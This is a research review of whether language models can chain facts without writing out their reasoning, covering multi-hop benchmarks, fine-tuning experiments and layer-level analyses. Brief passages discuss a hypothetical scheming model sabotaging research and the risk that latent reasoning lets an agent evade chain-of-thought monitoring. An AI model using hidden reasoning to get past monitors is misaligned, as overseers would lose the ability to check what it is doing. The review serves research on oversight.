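Gemini 3 Pro's lead shrank from 29 points to one. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini being much better at recalling who won which award. If so, much of its advantage on the full set comes from better recall, and it may be hardly better than Opus 4 at connecting two facts. But Gemini's score also fell slightly on questions that should have been easier. The changed prompt may have lowered its score, though Greenblatt thinks this unlikely. And on the element sums, which involve no prizewinners, Gemini 3 Pro was far ahead of Opus 4.5. It has probably improved at both recall and chaining, but these tests can't show how much of its advantage comes from each.

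Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty with countries and years, where the choice of facts made a bigger difference than any change of model has since. This also shows why Opus 4.5's 99.7% on single facts is not conclusive. A model can know a fact well enough to state it when asked, but not recall it quickly or strongly enough to use it in the middle of a forward pass.

Individual successes follow no obvious pattern either. Gemini 3 Pro could give the motto of the state whose number matched the atomic number of selenium, but it failed when the element was rhodium or cadmium. Greenblatt compared ten of its correct three-hop answers with ten wrong ones and found no strong patterns.

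### Doubts about the measurement

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest but was the hardest model to test. Greenblatt had to write the beginning of its answers to keep it from reasoning, and it may still have done some reasoning that the service he used to access it didn't return. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that this seriously inflated the results.

His best evidence against hidden reasoning is Gemini 3 Pro's near-chance score on four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 answered over 95% of those questions correctly when it could reason in writing, and Gemini would presumably do about as well. If Gemini had used hidden reasoning in one response out of five, it should have scored near 20%. He also limited responses to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and a much higher limit barely changed the results. If anything, the unusual set-up might have lowered Gemini's scores. Gemini was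 also given 20 worked examples before each question, which made it less likely to reason, so its conditions differed slightly from those of the other models.

A more lasting weakness is the narrow range of questions. Almost all concern elements, US states, famous people's dates and a handful of prizes, a limitation Greenblatt acknowledges. A model whose developer happened to train it on many lists of Oscar winners would do well here without being better at chaining facts in general. This may explain Gemini 3 Pro's results on the easier set.

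Another commenter asked why such contrived chains matter for safety, since a model planning to sabotage research would surely have read the relevant facts together somewhere. Greenblatt agreed that the facts a scheming model needs would be much more closely related than Tesla and radon. He values the questions mainly because models were surprisingly bad at them, which may point to a general weakness in what a network can do in one forward pass. If he is right, the scores probably understate what a model could work out about a familiar subject.

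### GPT-6 Astra

The models in Greenblatt's table are now old. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, did much better overall than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new questions, and it did at least as well on each one. Both models answered every question at least 20 times. The most informative questions are versions of one question, ordered by difficulty. In each, the model has to recall which inventor gave a capital city's airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname and give the element with that atomic number. The easiest version names the city, and the others describe it increasingly indirectly.

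| What the question names | Steps needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, on which Belgrade is the last capital downstream | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The tester concluded that Astra can do four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, while Sol can do two or three. In January 2026, no model that Greenblatt tested could do four hops.

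OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning in any of the responses. Astra also failed often on the longest chain, which would be odd if it had worked out the answers in text. The tester made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have read them in training.

Each row measures how reliably a model answers one question, not the share of such questions it could answer. With 50 attempts each, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be due to chance. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that knew only the form of the question would have about a one in seven chance of picking the right element. Astra's 20% on the longest chain, from 20 attempts, is therefore weak evidence that it completed all six steps. Its perfect score on the three-step version is much harder to explain by luck.

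It would be unwise to add Astra to Greenblatt's table as if it continued the same trend, because the two sets of questions have different facts and different risks of guessing. The ladder also comes from a handful of questions that the tester found most instructive, and Sol did badly on all of them. A better comparison would give both models new questions from Greenblatt's templates, because his published examples have been online since January and newer models may have trained on them.

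Astra's lead seems to extend beyond trivia to mathematics. Early estimates suggested that without a chain of thought it could solve competition problems that take people about 30 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that take people two or three minutes. This time limit had been doubling roughly once a year, so the same gain would have taken three to four years at the old pace.

A jump of that size is hard to attribute to scale. Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes information through some of the same layers more than once, which could give it several chances to look up a fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, not the loop. The tester found this unconvincing because greater intelligence does not explain how a network fits more lookups into the same hidden computation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without a version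 of Astra that has the same training but no loop.

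## Why do facts taught by fine-tuning fail to combine?

Fine-tuning seems to store a new fact in a way that lets a model repeat it but not easily use it to look up another fact. Balesni and colleagues taught four models pairs of linked, invented facts, with the two facts in each pair in separate documents. None of the models could combine the facts without a chain of thought, and GPT-4o did no better than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Later experiments suggest that how a model learns facts affects its ability to combine them much more than the model's size does.

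### The two-hop curse

The researchers invented 693 triplets of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. They trained the models on both facts in every triplet. For 450 triplets, they also trained them on the two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?), both with and without a chain of thought, and then tested them on the same question for the other 243. Each question and answer had 30 wordings, which made (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

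Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts well and could usually combine them in a chain of thought, but all four scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the correct city was almost the same as the loss on a city taken from another question, so they were not making gradual progress too small to show up in accuracy. Leaving the two-hop examples out of Llama's training made no difference to its immediate answers.

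However, this is fairly weak evidence about the effect of model size. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini even with a chain of thought, perhaps because OpenAI's fine-tuning service is less effective at teaching GPT-4o new facts. The researchers also had no losses for GPT-4o, so they could have missed a small improvement.

### Two remedies that failed

One possible cause is that the model stores the first fact in a later layer than the second, so it finds the bridge entity too late to use the second fact. But if facts were stored in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50%, whereas it is at chance.

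To test this, Balesni and colleagues trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, so that the model would store the first facts in earlier layers. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop examples. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

They also tried to make the model identify the bridge entity internally, by adding a term to the training loss:

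$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + c\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on the text, and $c$ sets the weight of the added term. In one version, $L_{\text{aux}}$ was low when the vector in layer 10 of 32, just after the words "Russ's spouse", predicted the name Hay. In the other, it was low when that vector resembled the one the network uses for Hay as an input word. In both versions, the added loss fell to zero on the training questions, but the model didn't learn to identify the bridge entity in new questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would have completed the second hop if it had identified that entity.

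### When models do combine new facts

Llama answered some two-hop questions immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." This may not be chaining, because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, such a document trains the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. Adding a few details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed better than chance.

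Llama also had some success without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts. Some models do poorly even at this kind of in-context reasoning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to follow a link to one of three people and give that person's year of birth. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, and all the other models scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With 500 tokens of background text in the prompt, most of the larger models' advantage disappeared.

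The most informative exception combines an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which depends on the real fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and got about 20% of the two-hop questions right when answering immediately.

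If the model could always chain two facts it knew, it would have scored about 64% rather than 20%, so it failed to chain them most of the time. Some of its correct answers were probably guesses. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) repeated the test with the same model, which got 8% right before learning any of the new facts and 17% afterwards. The improvement is still good evidence of chaining, because no earlier text could have linked an invented person to Odersky.

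This result changed the paper's conclusion. In the first version, from 2024, Balesni and colleagues suggested that the failure might be a fundamental limitation of language models. The later version, which added the experiment with real facts, concludes that models can chain facts but do so unreliably. The experiment also rules out the simplest explanation, that facts learned by fine-tuning can never be combined with other facts.

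### One entity in two roles

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the facts fail to combine because the bridge entity, which links them, has two roles. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce Hay as an output, while learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to use Hay as an input. Nothing in the training requires the internal representation for one role to work in the other. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes the name and then reads it. Wang and Sun explain the reversal curse in a very similar way.

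Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this idea in small transformers. They took the vector a network formed just before naming the bridge entity and inserted it where the network would normally read that name. The network could not then retrieve the second fact if the bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example.

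Adding training examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself raised accuracy on new two-hop questions to nearly 100% in the simplest version of the task, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations per starting entity grew. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a simplified model, because without them the two representations stay almost unrelated.

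These correct answers do not necessarily come from two steps, though. In Lin and colleagues' simplest network, the score for a candidate answer $c$ is a sum of one number for each item in the question:

$$\text{score}(c) = W_{a,c} + W_{r_1,c} + W_{r_2,c}$$

Suppose $a$ is Russ, $r_1$ is "spouse" and $r_2$ is "birthplace". The two relations only narrow the answer down to cities, so $W_{a,c}$ has to single out Showing. Russ's entry is the same for every city unless training includes the extra examples, which fill in the correct entry for the same reason that "The name of Alice is Alice" helped with reversed facts. This links Russ directly to Showing, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. As the task became more complex, larger networks lost accuracy in much the same way, so they may have used the same shortcut.

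Measurements of how much information models of different sizes can store also support the two-role explanation. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* finds that a model seems to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if it can use a chain of thought. A larger model has more room for the second copy, but training must still lead it to learn that copy.

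### Practice in the second position

Zhang and colleagues investigated what could give that reason to a model. Their eight-layer network learned 40,000 facts about 2,000 abstract entities. They used 95% of the facts to build 273,600 two-hop training examples and showed the network the other 5% only as single facts. The table calls facts from the 95% "practised". All the test questions were new combinations of facts.

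| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Seen only alone | Almost 0% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Almost 0% |

The network had learned all the individual facts, but it could use a fact as the second step only if that fact came from the practised group. Even with practised facts, it memorised its training chains early and began to answer new ones only after much more training.

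A fact that never appears in a chain is missing from the upper layers, where a two-hop question requires it. In such a question, the network identifies the bridge entity by layer 5, so layers 6 to 8 have to look up the second fact. But when the network learns a fact on its own, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers learn only to pass it on as output.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by preventing layers 6 to 8 from using information about the entity in the question. Answers about single facts hardly changed, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. They also trained those layers further on the unpractised facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. This substantially improved performance in both failing conditions, although the new training included no chains of the unpractised facts.

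It is less clear why practice matters so little for the first fact. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found the same asymmetry and describes the success as a side effect of training on other facts that lead to the same bridge entity. From those facts, the network has already learned a usable representation of the entity, which a new fact can also produce. When the training data lacked such facts, the network failed.

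These findings fit the results of Balesni and colleagues well. In their main test, the models had never used either fact in a chain (the last row of the table), and practising on the other 450 triplets would not have put these facts in the right layers. There was also much less practice, with 450 chains for 900 facts, compared with 7.2 chains per practised fact in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

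The question about Scala is closer to the second row. The fact about Nadia is new, but pretraining may well have given the model practice in using what it knows about Scala as a second step. Nobody has checked whether Llama's pretraining text provided this practice, though Karmim and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies suggest that it matters.

### Using the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack facts stored in the lower layers, one solution is to reuse the same layers. Zhang and colleagues built a looped version of their network that passes information through the same four layers twice, so every fact is available for both steps. Accuracy rose to 97% when only one of the two facts was unpractised and to 84% when both were, although an appendix to the paper gives only about 60% for the hardest condition. With real facts from Wikidata, the looped network scored 79% when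 the second fact was unpractised and 66% when both were.

Size did matter for looped networks. Those with more layers learned faster and did better on unpractised facts, while a four-layer version reached only about 10% when both facts were unpractised. A loop lets a network reuse what it has learned, but only if the network has enough capacity.

The loop doesn't always work. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a similar network on only two chains per practised fact, and it never correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions about entities that had not appeared in any chain. They then added a mechanism that converts the bridge entity back into its input form between the two passes. Two of their three designs answered almost every question correctly, but only when they were trained to predict answers and nothing else.

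When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the best design reached an average peak of 78% and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts. GPT-6 Astra is also a looped transformer, but these results suggest that a loop alone may not explain its success with long chains.

### Teaching a fact in a usable form

Shi's experiments come closest to directly testing the two-role explanation in ordinary language models. They mostly changed facts about real people and things. For example, Shi taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, then asked it for the official language of her country. The model answered "Latvia". It had learned to produce the word but did not use it to look up the country's language.

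Shi then replaced the model's internal vector for "the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship" with the one that the original model forms when it reads the word "Latvia". Across 213 such questions, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the training method. Substituting vectors for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The second step must therefore have been intact, and the model failed because fine-tuning had given it the wrong representation of the bridge entity.

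The remedy is to train the model to produce the right vector itself. Let $h$ be its vector after a description of the bridge entity and $e$ the vector that the original model forms when it reads the entity's name. Shi adds this term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h-e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}$$

A further term keeps the model's representations of other people's countries unchanged. The training uses no two-hop questions, but it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49% on Balesni and colleagues' questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. The model scored 67% when the question named the real entity, which is a reasonable upper limit for its accuracy on the combined questions.

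Models trained with the losses that Balesni and colleagues added scored at most 22% on the same questions. Those losses targeted the bridge entity's representation as an output or input word, while Shi targeted the representation it has inside the network after the model has read it.

Increasing the model's size helped much less than Shi's method. On the 213 questions, Qwen's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 30% with 7 billion parameters and 38% with 14 billion, while Shi's method raised the smaller model's accuracy to 71%. The larger model is only twice the size of the smaller one, so a much larger model might still gain more.

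The method also needs a bridge entity that the model already knows, since otherwise there is no good vector to copy. It can't be applied directly to Hay, who exists only in the fine-tuning data. The method is therefore still untested on the original two-hop curse, where both facts and the bridge entity are invented.

### False successes and false failures

The later version of Balesni and colleagues' paper also extends their test on real facts to about twice as many models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. The gap between performance with and without a chain of thought seems to narrow with scale. This agrees with the rise in two-hop scores that Greenblatt found between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Balesni and colleagues don't treat the narrowing as proof that larger models chain facts better.

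Balesni and colleagues warn that researchers could both overestimate and underestimate a model's ability to combine facts. A model that correctly answers a question about real facts may have used a shortcut instead of reasoning. A model that fails on invented facts may do so because fine-tuning on a few hundred triplets is so unlike ordinary pretraining. Someone who saw only that failure might conclude that models have to write out their reasoning, and so rely too heavily on reading an AI agent's chain of thought to oversee it. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing this kind of oversight directly, by having agents attempt harmful tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning.

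## Is it model size or training data that drives the improvement?

In small networks trained from scratch, whether a model can chain facts depends largely on the training text, and size mostly affects how quickly it learns. Better training data is therefore a plausible explanation for recent progress. But nobody has published the same comparison for models like Gemini 3 Pro, and size may matter more in large models than these experiments suggest.

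### Separating size from data

Larger models have usually also been trained on more text, and newer models on different text. Training a small and a large model separately on an old and a new collection of text, then testing all four resulting models on two-hop questions, would help separate the effects of size and data.

| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 40% |
| Large model | 12% | 60% |

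The public usually sees only the scores of a small model trained on old text and a large model trained on new text, which differ by 50 points. The full table shows that training the small model on new text adds 30 points, while making the model larger but keeping the old text adds 2. The other 18 points appear only when both change, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the 50 is due to size.

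A fair experiment would train models of several sizes on the same text and test them on the same questions, using facts that all of them have learned. It would then repeat this with text that combines facts more or less often. The researchers would also have to choose whether to stop training each model after the same amount of text or the same amount of computation. Larger models use more computation on each word, so with equal computation they would train on less text.

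### People who never appear in a combined fact

Karmim and colleagues controlled the text by dividing their invented people into two halves, keeping each person in the same half as their friend and enemy. Only one half, the exposed half, appeared in combined facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining exposed people and the unexposed half.

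| Combined facts in pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, also written as structured data | 76% | 1% |

If the text names the friend, the model probably doesn't need to chain facts. Once it has read that Marcus Halloway's friend is Delia Crane, it can predict Ashford from her name. Writers usually name the person who links two related facts, so if ordinary text works the same way, seeing both facts on the same page may give a model little practice at chaining them.

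The 76% is less impressive than it looks, because the model may have remembered the answers from pretraining. A sentence about where Marcus's friend was born already states the answer to a two-hop question about Marcus. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they describe no step that kept the same combinations out of pretraining. The model scored only 1% on three-hop questions about exposed people, and in one breakdown of the results it named the right friend just 60% of the time. They suspect that it learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

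The 1% result for unexposed people is firmer evidence, but it doesn't rule out that more parameters would help. The two larger models in the size test seem to have learned only from single-fact biographies, so they would not have seen anyone's facts combined during pretraining. A better test would train a large model on combined facts about half the people and check whether it could apply what it learned to the other half. The researchers also cite the flat compositionality gap in GPT-3, but those models answered some two-hop questions rather than failing all of them.

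### Practice without combinations

A later experiment shows that a model can combine a fact with others even if it has only seen that fact on its own. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an eight-layer network on abstract facts. A two-hop question consisted of a starting entity and two relations, such as "Russ, spouse, birthplace". As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 5% of the facts appeared only on their own.

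They then added a second copy of each individual fact, with a blank symbol in front. In the copy, "birthplace" came third instead of second, as it would in a two-hop question. The network eventually answered all the test questions about the 5%, compared with almost none before. It still needed two-hop examples of other facts, and those facts also had to appear in the shifted format. With a larger and sparser set of facts, accuracy rose more slowly and had not reached 100% when training ended.

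This contradicts Karmim and colleagues' claim that exposure to combined facts is necessary, at least for a network this simple. It also strengthens the case that training data drives the improvement, because Venuto and Venuto changed only the training text. But ordinary sentences have no fixed third place for a relation, so the blank symbol is unlikely to work directly in a language model.

### The balance between single and combined facts

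That experiment's design comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). They varied $\varphi$, the ratio of combined facts in training to single facts that could be part of one. At a ratio of 7.2, the network had learned its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had answered at most 9.2% of new combinations correctly. It took roughly 50 times as many steps to answer nearly all of them. This long delay between memorising examples and generalising from them is called grokking. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished memorising.

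Increasing the number of entities while keeping the ratio of combinations to facts the same barely changed the pattern. More data helped only when it contained more combinations per fact.

They explain this by counting what the network has to store. Suppose there are $F$ single facts. A network that memorises everything must store the single facts and all the combined ones:

$$N_{\text{mem}} = F(1+\varphi)$$

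A network that chains facts needs one copy of each for the first step and at most one more for the second:

$$N_{\text{chain}} \le 2F$$

With 38,000 facts, chaining requires at most 76,000 stored items. Memorising requires 174,800 at a ratio of 3.6 combinations per fact, and 722,000 at a ratio of 18. Training included weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so favours solutions that need less storage. Chaining's advantage therefore grows with the number of combinations. As this account predicts, stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner.

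Larger networks behaved the same way but needed fewer training steps. This difference in speed could still matter a lot in practice, because developers don't normally train a language model for 50 times as long as it takes to memorise its text. If training stops early, a large model may have learned to chain facts while a small one trained on the same text has not. Size would then appear to create an ability that the small model would have gained with more training.

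The need for practice also depends on the task. Wang, Yue and colleagues trained a network to compare two entities, for example by age, and it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. It could look up both ages in the same layers, as models probably do with Greenblatt's sums, so it did not need a second copy of either fact.

### Longer chains need much more practice

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions a model needs as it learns to combine longer chains of facts. They trained GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, on individual facts, such as who Jennifer's instructor is, and on questions that chained two, three or four facts together. The table shows the smallest number of training questions, among those they tried, that gave over 80% accuracy on new questions.

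| Steps in the chain | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

The main cause is the number of ways to combine relations. With 20 relations there are 400 possible two-step sequences and 160,000 four-step ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough to learn four-step chains. The model still generalises, since 2 million questions are only an eighth of the possible four-step questions in the larger set.

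They also repeated the smaller version with larger models, which comes closest to the grid of sizes and texts described earlier.

| Training questions | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 three-step | 12.6% | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| 20,000 three-step | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 40,000 four-step | 9.2% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| 80,000 four-step | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Doubling the number of four-step questions raised accuracy from about 10% to almost 100% at every model size. Making the model about six times larger without adding questions raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. The large model did somewhat better with 8,000 three-step questions, so size may help when there is almost enough data. However, each result for the two larger models comes from a single run.

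The order of the training questions mattered more than model size. When the model learned two-step questions first, then three-step, then four-step ones, it needed only 100,000 four-step questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped much less. Architecture also matters. On a very similar three-step task, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that models that reuse their layers learned faster and reached higher accuracy than ordinary ones.

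All these experiments require the model to answer without writing out the steps. When it can write them, the best mix of training data may be quite different. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed amount of training between single facts and chains with every step written out. The best share of single facts generally rose as the chains got longer. Choosing data to improve written reasoning may therefore give a model less practice at chaining facts without writing out the steps.

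### Room for a second copy

Size has to matter at some point, because the number of parameters limits how much information a network can store. Earlier research put the limit at about 2 bits per parameter. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, by Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, used this figure to work out how small networks answer two-hop questions.

Suppose each of 1,000 people has 17 relations, such as a boss or a best friend, and each relation could point to anyone in the group. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the 17,000 facts take about 170,000 bits, not counting the space needed for names. There are also 17 × 17 × 1,000 = 289,000 two-hop questions, which a network could answer in three ways.

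| What the network stores | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once, used for both steps | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Each fact twice, once for each step | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 2,890,000 | 1,445,000 |

Storing each fact once should be enough only if the network writes out the answer to the first step. Johnston and colleagues trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. Storing each fact twice fitted their measurements best of the three options.

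In the example, a network with 120,000 parameters could store every fact and still lack the space to chain them all. Doubling its size would provide that space. But when the researchers left a fact out of one position in the two-hop training questions, their networks could not use it in that position, even after learning it on its own. The network trained by Zhang and colleagues was less limited and could often use an unpractised fact as the first step.

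The storage estimates are less certain than these tests. The networks held about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts instead of 2, and the bridge entity was no easier to find in networks that chained facts than in those that memorised answers.

Too many two-hop questions could also keep a network from learning to chain facts. When each person had only 4 relations, some small networks instead filled their limited space with memorised two-hop answers, though they had enough parameters to learn to chain. A larger network might have avoided this by having room for the single facts as well. If so, extra size helps some models find a better solution during training, even when a smaller model could in principle store that solution.

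### When a model is larger than it needs to be

Extra parameters can also make a model worse at out-of-context reasoning. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a set of linked facts and asked them to fill in missing ones. For example, a model trained on the facts that A is B's father and B is C's father should infer that A is C's grandfather. No training example states this rule, so the model has to infer it from other families in the data.

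One test used 310,116 real facts from the Freebase database. Larger models had lower loss on the training facts. After long training, however, loss on the missing facts fell and then rose again as the models grew, and the largest model was not always the most accurate. The larger models had overfitted, meaning they had learned their particular training examples at the expense of the general pattern.

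The researchers then looked for the smallest model that could reach the best possible result on each set of facts. That size grew with what they call graph search entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict a random walk from one fact to the next:

$$H(G) = N_e\,(\log\lambda + H^r)$$

Here $N_e$ is the number of entities, $\lambda$ measures how quickly the number of possible routes grows, and $H^r$ is the uncertainty about which relation comes next. The best model size rose by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of entropy. A more complex set of facts can therefore make a larger model worthwhile, which is another reason not to treat size and data as competing explanations.

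Karmim and colleagues cite an earlier version of this research as evidence that larger models can be worse at combining facts. The current version concludes, more cautiously, that a larger model can match the best result if training stops in time. The overfitting was probably also unusually severe, because in the main experiments on invented facts the models went through the same 100,000 facts about 100 times and were trained without weight decay, which had helped Wang, Yue and colleagues' networks to generalise. Commercial developers repeat most of their text far less often, so these results are a poor guide to whether their models are too large.

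### Models with public training data

A few language models are released with all their training text and with checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used two such families, OLMo 3 and Apertus. In one test, the prompt gave 90 to 102 biographical details about an unnamed historical figure, followed by a question such as who his doctor was. The model had to identify him from the details and recall his doctor from its training.

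After its first 2 trillion training tokens, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 could identify Hitler from these details about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Its ability to name a hidden city or function after fine-tuning also appeared and disappeared, while ordinary benchmark scores stayed stable. Averaging five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings on another test but did not remove them.

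Larger models generalised more often across these tests, but they showed the same swings on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple ways of solving a task compete with general ones for limited space in the network, and that the latest batch of text can change which one the model uses. They have not proved this, but whatever their cause, the swings make it hard to compare two released models, because a difference of 30 points could reflect size, data or just when training stopped.

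### What exposure could explain in the newest models

Gemini 3 Pro's answers to Greenblatt's questions are hard to explain by exposure during training, because the model must have done more than remember combined answers. Karmim and colleagues' model may have only remembered such answers.

But practice with each fact in other chains of reasoning can be enough, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' network, and ordinary text provides some of this practice. For example, the sentence "Lennon's wife was born in Tokyo" relies on a fact about Yoko Ono without naming her. A larger or better collection of text would contain more such sentences, so a newer model could improve at unusual combinations of facts without more parameters.

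Exposure might also explain why models did much better with countries than with years in Yang and colleagues' tests. Writers often refer to a country indirectly, as in "the singer's homeland", but rarely write about a year's events without giving the year. Nobody has tested this explanation by counting such phrases in training data.

Exposure cannot explain why filler tokens helped Gemini 3 Pro, because the model and its training were the same with and without them. GPT-6 Astra's success with four and five steps is also hard to attribute to exposure alone. Few sentences leave out three or four intermediate items, and in Yao and colleagues' experiments each additional step required four to ten times as many training questions. Practice with shorter chains may have reduced the exposure Astra needed, as it did for GPT-2, but Astra's looped design could also explain its success.

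OLMo 3 and Apertus would allow a more direct test. Researchers could search the training text for each fact in Greenblatt's questions and count how often it appears as an unstated second step. They could then compare the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models on facts with similar counts, using several checkpoints of each. If the larger model still did better on facts that both could recall, that would be good evidence that size itself helps.

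## Does the depth of a network limit how many facts it can chain?

An ordinary transformer can chain only a limited number of facts without writing out intermediate steps, because it has a fixed number of layers in which to compute its answer. But the models whose internals researchers have studied often seem to fail before they run out of layers, and extra layers help only if the network learns to use them during training.

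### The argument

As the question about Lennon's wife showed, a network needs a lookup for each fact in a chain, the lookups have to happen in order, and they all have to fit into one pass through its layers. If a lookup takes *c* layers, a network with *L* layers can chain at most *h* facts, where

$$h \le \frac{L}{c}$$

With 32 layers and seven layers per lookup, the limit would be four facts, unless the model can use a chain of thought.

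Complexity theory supports the general idea. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems, including some kinds of planning, need a long sequence of steps no matter how much work happens in parallel (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*).

The argument has gaps when applied to stored facts, though. The network can use a shortcut instead of a lookup, nobody has measured a general value for *c*, and a free layer helps only if it holds the fact the network needs next.

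### A two-hop question, layer by layer

Biran and colleagues traced how six models process questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, these are the average layers at which each stage first appeared in questions the model answered correctly.

| Layer | Stage |
|---|---|
| 9 | At the word "Imagine", the network's vector encodes John Lennon |
| 10 | Information that the answer depends on moves to the last word, "is" |
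| 14 | At "is", the vector encodes Yoko Ono |
| 27–28 | The layers start to push the output towards the predicted word |

The second lookup therefore has to rely on facts stored in the middle and upper layers. To test whether this causes failures, the researchers reran failed questions, taking a vector from a later layer and inserting it at the same word in an earlier one. This let the network use its lower layers again without any further training. Depending on the model and the word, this produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the failed questions with at least one pair of layers.

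This result is good evidence that some failures happen because the right information is in the wrong layer. It probably overstates the number of such failures, because a 32-layer network has 496 possible pairs of layers and some may have worked by luck.

Biran and colleagues also think that models fail when the bridge entity appears too late. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 12 on average in failed questions and at layer 9 in successful ones. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it typically appeared by layer 29 of 80 even in failed questions. That left about 50 layers for the second lookup, so a shortage of layers alone is a poor explanation for those failures.

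### Answers that appear before the bridge

In longer chains, the answer can become readable before the first bridge entity. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same decoding method on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. In four-hop questions, Llama's final answer was readable at the last word by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.6.

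Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many things associated with the words of the question, sometimes including the answer, and that later layers select from them. The answer could then be present before the first intermediate step, which would be impossible if the network worked strictly one hop at a time. When they disrupted the early layers at the last few words, GPT-J became much less likely to give the right answer. Llama 3 was affected far less, so the stronger model seems to depend less on this early recall.

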